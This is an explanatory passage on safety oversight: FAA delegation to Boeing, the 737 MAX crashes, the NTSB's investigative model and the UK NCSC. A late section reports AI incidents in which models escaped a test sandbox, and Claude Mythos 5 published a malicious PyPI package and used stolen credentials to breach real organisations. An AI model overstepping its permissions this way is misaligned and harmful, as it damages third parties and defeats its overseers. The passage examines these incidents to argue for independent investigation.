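Downer argued that the FAA had little choice but to delegate. Aviation engineers generally agree that a design can comply with all the rules and still be dangerous, so somebody has to judge what the test results mean. Judging them well depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. An experienced baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, for example, but an inspector cannot learn this from a recipe. The people with tacit knowledge of a new aircraft are its designers, and Downer thought the FAA would lack it even with unlimited money.

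However, the manufacturer's engineers are not independent. According to Downer, the FAA deals with this by judging the engineers instead of the aircraft. It asks which of them are competent and honest, and which would object if something looked wrong. He called this second-order regulation, which requires less knowledge than designing an aircraft. Downer borrowed a distinction from fellow sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between the expertise needed to contribute to a field and the expertise needed to hold a serious conversation with those who do. An FAA engineer with the second kind can learn from years of such conversations which teams other engineers respect and which designs worry them. Much of this information is gossip, but Downer considered it essential.

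Regulators in other fields also described judging the people who do the work. One at Britain's Ministry of Defence said that a single company could contain teams he would trust with safety-critical work and others he would not trust to program a fruit machine. In 1998 the US National Research Council recommended that the FAA make this its main approach and spend its engineering effort on the competence and integrity of design organisations instead of looking for faults in particular designs.

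The argument is convincing about what regulators need to know, but less so about why they lack it. The FAA once set up a programme of in-house specialists to advise on difficult technical decisions. It identified 23 subjects that needed a specialist, but authorised only 11 posts and filled 8. A 2004 audit of the training records of 90 certification engineers found that 43 percent had received little or no technical training that directly supported their certification work. These are failures of hiring and training, and money could have fixed at least some of them. Tacit knowledge also moves with people when they change employers. A Boeing engineer who joins the FAA brings years of it, although it will gradually go out of date.

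### The shared interest in safety

Several official investigations over three decades largely dismissed concerns about the apparent conflict of interest in delegation, which critics such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader attacked as an honour system. The National Academy of Sciences in 1980 and the GAO in 2004 gave much the same reason, that manufacturers also want safe aircraft because crashes lead to lawsuits and lost sales.

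The sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out that aviation has unusually strong incentives for safety, because crashes are immediate and public, and the victims can include members of Congress and industry executives. The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, for example, had a series of well-known accidents in the 1970s and 1980s. Chance could arguably explain its record, but passengers lost confidence in it, and TWA bought full-page advertisements to say that it owned none. Airlines cancelled their options to buy DC-10s, few bought its successor, and the company eventually had to merge with Boeing. Engineers also have personal reasons to be careful. One told Downer that everyone on a project knows their own families will fly on the aircraft.

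Downer found the argument credible but had doubts. A manufacturer may stake the whole company on a new design, and failing to get it certified can be enormously expensive, so commercial pressure probably affects how much risk it tolerates. An engineer who helped build a system is also unlikely to be its most impartial judge. If self-interest were enough, certification would be unnecessary. In 1993 the GAO itself had called the growth of delegation a significant problem. Even so, Downer concluded that these criticisms were largely moot, because almost everyone agreed that there were few alternatives to delegation.

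He also noticed a problem that remains even when the regulator and the industry honestly share a goal. Both define a safe aircraft as one that does not crash, but about 80 percent of American airline accidents are survivable, meaning a human body can tolerate the impact. By some estimates, fire, smoke or fumes cause about three quarters of the deaths in those accidents. Campaigners have asked for smoke hoods, sprinklers and backward-facing seats. Airlines resist the cost and do not want to alarm passengers, and the FAA finds it hard to press for such measures while it defines safety this way.

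### The 737 MAX

In 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, and in 2011 Boeing responded with the 737 MAX. Designing a new aircraft would have taken too long, so Boeing put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX therefore needed only an amended type certificate, which allows some parts of an aircraft that have not changed significantly to meet older rules. Boeing also wanted 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it.

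The larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls. Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

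In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed high readings of both the angle of attack and the force on the aircraft, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, flight tests showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the force condition, so a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now activate MCAS. The limit applied separately to each activation, so if the pilots corrected the stabiliser with the switches on their control columns, MCAS could move it again five seconds later.

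#### What the FAA knew

Boeing did not send the FAA updated certification documents describing the stronger MCAS. In a June 2020 timeline, the Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the department's internal watchdog, found that some of the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but certification engineers and the specialists who set pilot training told investigators that they did not. The training specialists agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, believing that it would act only in rare conditions. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) describes the watchdog's conclusion that Boeing had not reported the scope and possible safety effects of its changes.

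The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS for itself but, according to Insurance Journal (2020), handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process. Gates (2021) explained that the FAA generally relied on manufacturers to say which changes were significant, and that Boeing did not flag MCAS as one.

Boeing's designees knew of problems with the 737 MAX that the FAA did not know about. The main account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Designees knew about this test, but nobody told the FAA. In 2015 a designee asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable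 to the failure of a single sensor, the fault that later caused two crashes, but the question was not passed on to the FAA. The staff concluded that designees had raised important problems within Boeing but had failed to inform the FAA.

#### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the cut-off switches in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

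The FAA then told pilots how to respond to such a failure, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In a risk analysis that winter, it estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a correction. The agency was counting on informed pilots to cope until the new software was ready. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX soon after takeoff, and MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

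The FAA grounded the MAX three days later. In its later review, the FAA (2022) listed the reliance on one sensor, the repeated commands and the size of the stabiliser movement as separate safety issues.

#### Two official verdicts

The House committee's staff blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which they attributed to regulatory capture. They cited a survey of FAA safety staff, conducted for the agency, in which 54 percent of those who certify aircraft said the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately, and 56 percent said outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

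In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, and that this process led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. The agency's guidance did not adequately address new technology in an old design, and the structure of Boeing's ODA unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

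Boeing and the FAA mostly followed the certification process, and it still produced an aircraft that could crash because one sensor failed. This milder verdict is in some ways more worrying. If they had broken the rules, the remedy would have been to enforce them.

### Where the arguments for delegation failed

Boeing had an interest in safety, since the crashes cost it around $20 billion and led to a 20-month grounding and the departure of its chief executive. But a crash was only a possible future cost, while the cost of simulator training was certain and written into a contract. The shared-interest argument assumes that managers know about a danger and weigh it properly. At Boeing, the knowledge was scattered among engineers, test pilots and managers, some of whom had reasons not to ask further questions. So the argument probably holds for most of the risks manufacturers face, but fails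 where a company has convinced itself that a risk is small.

Downer's case for delegation holds up better, but only in part. Engineers who hadn't designed MCAS could still have judged it. Any competent FAA engineer who had heard that it could repeatedly push the nose down by 2.5 degrees based on a single sensor would have asked what happens when the sensor fails, as Boeing's own designee did. But the FAA didn't know there was a question to ask. This supports Downer's claim that regulators depend on insiders, but it weakens his suggestion that objections to the designee system are moot. Giving a designee a duty to report that question to the FAA, and a safe way to do so, might have been enough.

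The MAX is also a test of second-order regulation by its own standard, because the FAA had plenty of evidence about how far to trust Boeing. By 2015 it had 13 open enforcement investigations against the company, over problems such as tools left inside aircraft and subcontractors who falsified records. Many concerned Boeing's failure to correct faults it already knew about. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 cost Boeing $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. It specified that the two most senior people in the ODA unit "will not advocate" for Boeing, which suggests that they had been doing so. In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of the designees who replied reported possible undue pressure. If the FAA's job was to judge the people, it had reason to trust these people less, but during the same period it delegated the final approval of MCAS to them.

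### Congress's repairs

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates a finding on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA also regained the authority to approve each member of an ODA unit, and managers who interfere with a member's work can face fines.

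That month, staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee alleged that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how pilots react to an MCAS failure. The tests were for returning the MAX to service, so the alleged interference happened after the crashes, when both organisations were under intense scrutiny.

The Act also required an outside panel to examine Boeing's safety culture and its ODA unit. The panel included people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other manufacturers. It began work in March 2023, reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. Its *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which the FAA published in February 2024, contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

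Boeing had reorganised the unit by then, which reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with its members or punish them. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Some engineers had new supervisors on paper but still reported to their old ones. A member's company supervisor, who influenced their pay and career, could also take part in the annual audit of their work for the FAA. Any inspector whose salary depends on the firm they inspect has a version of this problem, including an outside auditor hired by an AI company.

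Two of the panel's findings concerned the FAA's own conduct. In some cases, FAA managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either. A unit member who stood up to Boeing could therefore still be overruled by the FAA. The panel also found that FAA staff sometimes asked unit members for information outside their formal duties, such as problems with suppliers. It told the agency to stop pressing them for it. This was sensible protection for the engineers, but Downer thought a regulator learns whom to trust through such conversations, and a formal reporting system will pick up only what people are willing to put in writing.

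The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) lists 44 recommendations addressed to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA agreed with all of them.

Pressure on designees continued while the panel was interviewing people. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

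### Taking turns at the factory

The FAA had also taken back the power of Boeing's unit to issue the airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft as it left the factory. It did so for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022, after production problems. When it let the MAX fly again in November 2020, the FAA (2020) said it would review each new aircraft individually and in person.

In September 2025 the FAA began a trial to return the power to issue certificates to Boeing. From the 29th, the two issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA 2025). On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that eight months of data had shown "comparable production quality findings" regardless of who issued the certificates (FAA 2026). Boeing regained the power for all new MAX and 787 aircraft three days later. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in an interview that week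 that the goal was to be "more collaborative" with Boeing without softening the rules (Shepardson 2026).

This was a better test than regulators usually run. Because the FAA's and Boeing's inspectors alternated weeks, both saw aircraft from the same production lines at about the same time. Comparing Boeing's inspections in 2025 with the FAA's in 2023 would have confused differences between the inspectors with changes in the factory. If Boeing's inspectors had been much more lenient, they should have reported fewer problems, and apparently they did not.

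But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them and that the company stood to regain a valuable power. They had every reason to be careful for eight months, so the result is weaker evidence of how they will behave in three years. Matching findings also don't establish accuracy, because both groups of inspectors can miss the same things. The FAA could have learned more by having both groups inspect the same aircraft independently, or by checking whether each group found planted faults. The announcement also included no counts and no standard for how close the findings had to be to qualify as comparable.

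The trial probably had too few aircraft to show much about rare defects. If Boeing built MAX jets near its limit of 42 a month, along with a few 787s, roughly 400 aircraft were available, or about 200 for each group of inspectors. If one aircraft in 500 had a particular serious defect, each group would have had about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it.

A final inspection also has limited value whoever does it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA was issuing all MAX certificates at the time, so its inspectors had passed that aircraft. The bolts belonged behind the cabin's interior wall, where nobody could see them at the end of production. The FAA therefore had a good reason to return the power, which was to let its inspectors spend more time watching critical stages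 of assembly instead of signing certificates. Whether they do so will matter more than who signs.

The trial also had no bearing on the delegation of design approval, which is what went wrong in 2016. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design. The Lion Air and Ethiopian aircraft could have passed that check, because the dangerous version of MCAS was part of the design. To test the delegation of design approval, the FAA would have to give the same safety assessment to its own engineers and to Boeing's designees and compare what each group questioned. That would be expensive, and it might confirm Downer's suspicion that the FAA's engineers could not do the work alone.

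### The European alternative

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also relies on manufacturers' engineers, but does not treat them as its representatives. A company that designs large aircraft must obtain a design organisation approval by showing that it has competent staff, an internal system for checking designs, and people who verify compliance independently of the designers. The company then declares in its own name that a design meets the rules. EASA chooses which parts to examine itself, based mainly on how new or complex a feature is, how serious a failure would be and how well the company has performed before. It accepts the company's declaration for the rest.

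This is close to second-order regulation written into law. It avoids putting engineers in the position of an American designee, who is supposed to represent the government while working for Boeing. It also makes responsibility clearer, because nobody can mistake a company's declaration for a government finding. But the company still pays the engineers who verify compliance, and EASA still has to choose the right features to examine. If a company describes a dangerous feature as minor, EASA could overlook it just as the FAA did.

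EASA had accepted the MAX in 2017. Under an agreement between the two agencies, each relied heavily on the other's certification of aircraft built in its territory, so the FAA's misunderstanding of MCAS carried over into EASA's approval. After the second crash, EASA grounded the MAX a day before the FAA did and said it would review the design itself. The review covered the rest of the flight controls as well as MCAS, and EASA's pilots flew their own tests in September 2020.

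On the day the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again, Fortune (2020) reported that EASA was satisfied with the American-led review and would soon lift its own ban. EASA did so in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, with some extra conditions. It allowed crews to disable a false stall warning that had distracted the pilots in both accidents, and it temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision landing approaches. Boeing also agreed to develop a third source of angle-of-attack data, so that a computer could identify which of two disagreeing sensors was wrong.

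## The NTSB: crash investigators who can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States, along with serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It works out the probable cause and recommends ways to prevent a repeat. It cannot write a safety rule, ground an aircraft or order a manufacturer to change a design. It is also small, with a staff of 416 in September 2025 and annual funding of $145 million to handle more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

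### Evidence and the party system

The Board's legal powers are for gathering evidence. Its investigators can enter an accident site, take custody of wreckage and inspect company records, and the Board can subpoena documents or testimony. Airliners must carry flight recorders, which the operator has to hand over after an accident. The Board reads them in its own laboratory, so an airline cannot choose which parts of a cockpit recording the investigators hear.

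The Board has only a few hundred staff, who cannot know every aircraft in detail, so it brings in outside experts through the party system. It invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge to join an investigation as parties, usually the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part by right. The parties' engineers join groups on subjects such as engines or structures, each led by an NTSB investigator, and help establish the facts. The parties do not take part in the analysis or decide the cause, but they can submit written views. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party.

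Parties also agree not to release information about the investigation. In June 2024, a Boeing executive told reporters details of the inquiry into the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX. The Board cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's evidence, told the company to expect subpoenas, and barred it from questioning witnesses at the upcoming hearing. Losing access hurts a manufacturer because it wants to learn quickly whether its other aircraft have the same fault.

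The Board publishes its evidence and its final report. Lawyers may not use the report in a lawsuit for damages, which makes companies a little less afraid to be candid. When the Board sends a recommendation to the FAA, the Transportation Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it and giving reasons for any refusal. Private companies that receive recommendations don't have to reply.

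The NTSB also faults regulators. In the Alaska Airlines case, it found that Boeing had not given its factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight, and its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists the FAA's ineffective surveillance of Boeing as a contributing cause. An FAA investigation would have had to fault the agency's own inspectors to reach the same conclusion.

### Leaving the regulator

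For decades the regulator investigated itself. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Commerce Department responsible for determining the causes of crashes, and the department also licensed pilots and ran the radio beacons they steered by. In 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri, killing Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The department's inquiry blamed the airline, TWA, which blamed the department's beacon. A Senate committee largely sided with TWA.

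Congress created a separate Air Safety Board in 1938, but President Roosevelt abolished it two years later and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board. That board also wrote safety rules until the FAA took over that job in 1958. In 1967 Congress set up the NTSB inside the new Department of Transportation, alongside the FAA. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 moved it out of the department the following year. Congress reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies, since an accident may expose faults in the department that regulates transport.

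In the history thesis *Divided by Design*, Woolard (2026) argues that this separation was necessary for the fall in American airline deaths because it let accident findings feed back into rules. The mechanism is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence for it because jet engines, better radar and flight simulators arrived over the same decades, and accident rates also fell in countries that organised their inquiries differently.

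The president still has some power over the Board, even though it is separate from the Department of Transportation. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and by law the president can remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump removed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and Brown sued.

### The DC-10 cargo door

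The Board was still inside the transport department when it investigated the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. Many aircraft doors work like a bath plug, so that the pressure inside holds them shut. The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards and relied on latches. An electric motor closed the latches, and a baggage handler then pulled down an outside handle, which slid locking pins into place behind them. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins were supposed to jam and stop the handle from moving. But a strong push could bend the weak linkage, so that the handle went down and the door looked locked.

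On 12 June 1972, the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 burst open over Windsor, Ontario, shortly after the plane left Detroit. Air rushed out of the cargo hold, and the air pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down into the hold, damaging the control cables that ran through the floor. The captain had practised in a simulator how to steer a DC-10 using its engines, and he landed back at Detroit with all 67 people alive.

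On 6 July the NTSB recommended changing the lock so that nobody could close the handle unless the pins were fully engaged. It also recommended putting vents between the cabin and the rear hold, so that the floor would survive even if a door opened.

The FAA's regional office in Los Angeles had begun drafting an airworthiness directive, a binding order to airlines to fix a fault. Instead, FAA head John Shaffer agreed by telephone with the president of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division that the agency would issue no directive on the lock. The company would fix the doors through service bulletins, which airlines could follow at their own pace. Shaffer told the Board that full venting might not be feasible. That same summer, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the doors, warned his managers in a memo that cargo doors would inevitably come open over the next twenty years,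 and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair did not pass the warning on, partly because it feared having to pay for the repairs.

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door minutes after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control, and all 346 people on board died in what was then the deadliest air accident in history. McDonnell Douglas had recorded that aircraft's lock as strengthened before delivery, but its workers had not done the work. The FAA then made the door changes compulsory, and in 1975 it ordered stronger floors or better venting in wide-bodied airliners.

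The Board identified both weaknesses within four weeks of a flight on which nobody died, which is about as well as an investigator can do. A 737 MAX flight also survived that aircraft's fault before another crashed, but nobody investigated the first flight in time. In 1972 the Board had no way to make the FAA act, or to check whether the factory had done what it promised.

A binding order on the lock might not have saved the Turkish aircraft. It would have put pressure on everyone to check, but the factory's paperwork already showed the work as complete. The vents would probably have saved the aircraft, because they would have worked even if the door had been closed or modified incorrectly. The FAA had found the vent recommendation impractical, but it changed its position within about a year of the Paris crash.

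### How often the advice is taken

The NTSB's acceptance rate is the usual evidence that its advice works. According to the agency, recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. The rate has hardly moved for decades. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists it as 80.5 percent in 1988 and 82.2 percent in 2008. This stability suggests that the rate is a running total, which one bad year would barely change.

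The figure makes the Board look somewhat more effective than it is. It leaves out recommendations that are still open, of which there were 1,143 in September 2025, so a regulator that stalls does not count as refusing. The Board also decides for itself which responses are acceptable, and it accepts some alternatives to what it asked for. Results vary by industry. In 2025 the Board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable across all transport, but in aviation it closed 17 as acceptable and 8 as unacceptable. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), a railway magazine story, cites a journalism centre's count that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. The centre may have counted harder cases, but the gap is so large that the railway regulator is probably less responsive than others.

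However, the rate doesn't count changes that companies make before the Board recommends anything. The Board recorded 356 such changes in 2025. For example, after a light rail vehicle overran the end of the line at a station near Philadelphia, the operator worked with investigators and cut the approach speed at its terminal stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour.

### Objections to the model

Investigations are slow. The Board took four and a half years to report on the 1994 crash of a USAir Boeing 737 near Pittsburgh, which killed 132 people. It found that a jammed valve had most likely made the rudder move opposite to the pilots' command. Other 737s kept flying with the same type of valve during the investigation. But the Board can issue recommendations before its final report. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the Board sent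 the FAA urgent recommendations within six weeks, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them at once.

A second complaint is that investigators depend on the manufacturer's data and engineers. The RAND Corporation, which had reviewed the Board's methods at its request, warned in 2000 that parties facing lawsuits had reasons to steer an inquiry. In the Pittsburgh case, Boeing supplied much of the expertise on the rudder and argued that a pilot's own pedal input could explain the crash. The Board was able to reject that view because it had its own engineers and because the pilots' union, also a party, had strong reasons to challenge Boeing's account. The system is weaker when all the parties share an interest, or when none of them knows about the crucial document, as with the Convair memo.

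Cost is the most common reason for refusing a recommendation, and sometimes it is a good one. The Board has long wanted children under two to have their own seats and restraints on aircraft. The FAA declined to require this because some families would not pay for the extra ticket and would drive instead, which is more dangerous. The Board is not accountable for what its recommendations cost, so a regulator that accepted all of them would probably make mistakes.

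The dispute over the Washington collision is harder to excuse. Most aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their position. Since 2008 the Board has recommended that they also carry equipment that receives these broadcasts and warns pilots of nearby traffic. A bill to require this, the ROTOR Act, failed in the House of Representatives, where opponents cited the cost and called the system "emerging technology", according to AVweb's *NTSB*. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) told lawmakers that a rival bill, the ALERT Act, would leave out many of its recommendations. The bill's sponsors then sought the Board's technical help and revised the text, according to a March statement from the NTSB (2026). The House passed the bill in April, but Congress left for its August recess without agreeing on a final version, WTOP (2026) reported. The Board's investigation had produced 50 recommendations,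 but its chairwoman could only urge Congress to hurry.

### AI incidents without an investigator

AI developers have begun to report their own incidents, and no public body has the job of investigating them. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an episode that included a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

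The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but an outside contractor's test environment had an open connection. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

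Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew that account in September, after its researchers had rerun the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not much change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic instead attributed the model's behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the model's own statements about its beliefs.

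Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself and publishing the Mythos 5 transcript. But the company chose what to search, which questions to ask and how to rate the severity of the answers. Its first search missed a fourth incident, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, although its final stage relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that looked suspicious.

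METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. These terms are generous, but METR has them only because Anthropic invited it to investigate, whereas in a crash inquiry the investigator decides whether the manufacturer takes part.

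METR's other work for Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but did not block or redact anything. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, which may well be true. The NTSB also handles trade secrets, but under rules that the manufacturer does not write.

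A government tester is not automatically the right investigator either. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that one of its cyber tests had gone wrong, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that this test also involved Mythos 5. The institute was candid about the incident, but it was examining its own safeguards, much as the Commerce Department once examined its own beacons. An institute would have the same conflict of interest if a model it had tested before release later caused harm.

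### Proposals for an incident regime

The commentators Arnold and Llerena wrote after the Hugging Face breach that everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams reported that they want a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB, with power to compel documents and testimony and freedom to work with outside experts such as METR. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent researchers should investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth, and ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment gave rise to them. Documents alone would not answer those questions, and investigators would probably have to rerun the model, as Anthropic's researchers did. This is an advantage over aviation, where investigators cannot repeat a crash many times with one detail changed, but it requires the developer's model, often without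 its safeguards, and a lot of computing power.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a more complete system. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, including AI near misses like the aircraft one over Windsor. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then examine the model, including some of its internal workings, and require every relevant developer to improve its safety and security.

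The last power combines the jobs of the NTSB and the FAA. It would prevent another informal agreement like Shaffer's, but the agency would later have to investigate failures of fixes it had ordered, the conflict Congress removed in 1974. Ortega's scheme also covers only publicly released models. The four Claude incidents happened in internal testing, and one involved an unreleased research model, so the scheme as written would have missed at least that one. Ortega noted that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

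Congress has concentrated on reporting. Besides the FRONTIER Act, PYMNTS describes a separate incident-reporting proposal from Senator Jerry Moran, who thought it might pass more easily by itself. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have sent the reports to the Commerce Department, which investigated air crashes in 1935. These reports would let officials see patterns across companies, as the NTSB does with accidents. But they would still contain the developer's own account of what happened, and Anthropic's July account held up for less than two months.

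## The UK National Cyber Security Centre: public advice from inside an intelligence agency

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells British organisations how to protect their computers and helps them when an attack gets through. Like the NTSB, it cannot order anyone to take its advice. Unlike the NTSB, which Congress separated from every other agency, the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers.

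### Why it belongs to GCHQ

The UK's pairing of security advice with intelligence work dates from the founding of GCHQ's predecessor in 1919. The government publicly gave the new body the job of advising departments on the security of their codes, and secretly told it to break other countries' codes. The advisory side eventually became the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), which worked mostly for government and the armed forces.

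By 2015 ordinary companies needed this kind of advice too, but it was hard to know whom to ask. Cyber security work was split among several bodies: CESG; CERT-UK, an incident team in the Cabinet Office; a body answering to MI5 that advised the operators of power stations and other infrastructure; and the Centre for Cyber Assessment, which wrote threat reports for policymakers. George Osborne, then Chancellor, complained of an "alphabet soup" of agencies and announced a single centre in November 2015. The NCSC opened in October 2016. It absorbed CESG, CERT-UK and the Centre for Cyber Assessment, and took over the MI5 body's cyber work.

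Osborne put the centre in GCHQ because most of the government's expertise was already there, and Britain had too few specialists to staff two organisations. Being part of GCHQ also gives the NCSC access to secret information. GCHQ can sometimes see a hostile state preparing an attack, and the NCSC can then warn the target. A separate agency would have to wait for GCHQ to decide what to pass on.

Germany, by contrast, moved the code security staff of its foreign intelligence service into a new Federal Office for Information Security under the Interior Ministry in 1991, so that the people advising the public would no longer work for an intelligence agency.

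Being part of GCHQ made the NCSC harder to trust. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that GCHQ had collected internet traffic in bulk from undersea cables and broken into Belgacom, a Belgian telephone company. Three years later, the NCSC was asking telephone companies to share confidential information with it. The NCSC tried to be more open than GCHQ. It took offices in central London instead of at GCHQ's base in Cheltenham, and its first technical director, Ian Levy, blogged at length under his own name, though many of his colleagues still sign their articles with a first name and an initial.

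### How it got people to listen

The NCSC's guidance is free, and much of it is written for non-specialists. It often explains why a common security rule is bad. For decades, employers made staff change their passwords every month or two. CESG and then the NCSC advised against this, because people forced to change passwords choose weaker ones and reuse them with small variations. Advice like this saves people trouble, which is probably the easiest way for an adviser without powers to win a reputation.

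The NCSC's first big test came in May 2017, when it was seven months old. The WannaCry malware locked computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment, disrupting at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. The NCSC coordinated the technical response and published advice through the weekend. A young British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, had stopped the spread by registering a web address that the malware checked before running, and the NCSC helped by publishing his account on its website.

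Besides giving advice, the NCSC runs free defensive services. One looks for websites that impersonate British organisations, and a contractor then asks the hosting companies to remove them. The NCSC cannot compel the hosts to do so, but most do not want to keep fraudulent sites online. Another service blocks public bodies' computers from connecting to addresses known to be malicious.

In February 2018 Levy published a report on the first year's results. The typical time a fake government site stayed online fell from 42 hours before the service began to 10 hours afterwards. Britain's share of the world's visible phishing sites (sites built to steal passwords and other private information) fell from over 5 percent to about 3 percent. These before-and-after figures do not prove that the service caused the whole change, and criminals may have moved their sites abroad. But few security agencies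 had published any measurements of their own work, and the report also described what had gone badly.

The NCSC also offers organisations ways to check their own security. Cyber Essentials, which the government launched in 2014, is a certificate for five basic controls, such as installing security updates promptly. The government requires it for some contracts. Ministers often cite insurers' figure that organisations with these controls make 92 percent fewer claims, but firms that get the certificate are probably more careful in other ways too.

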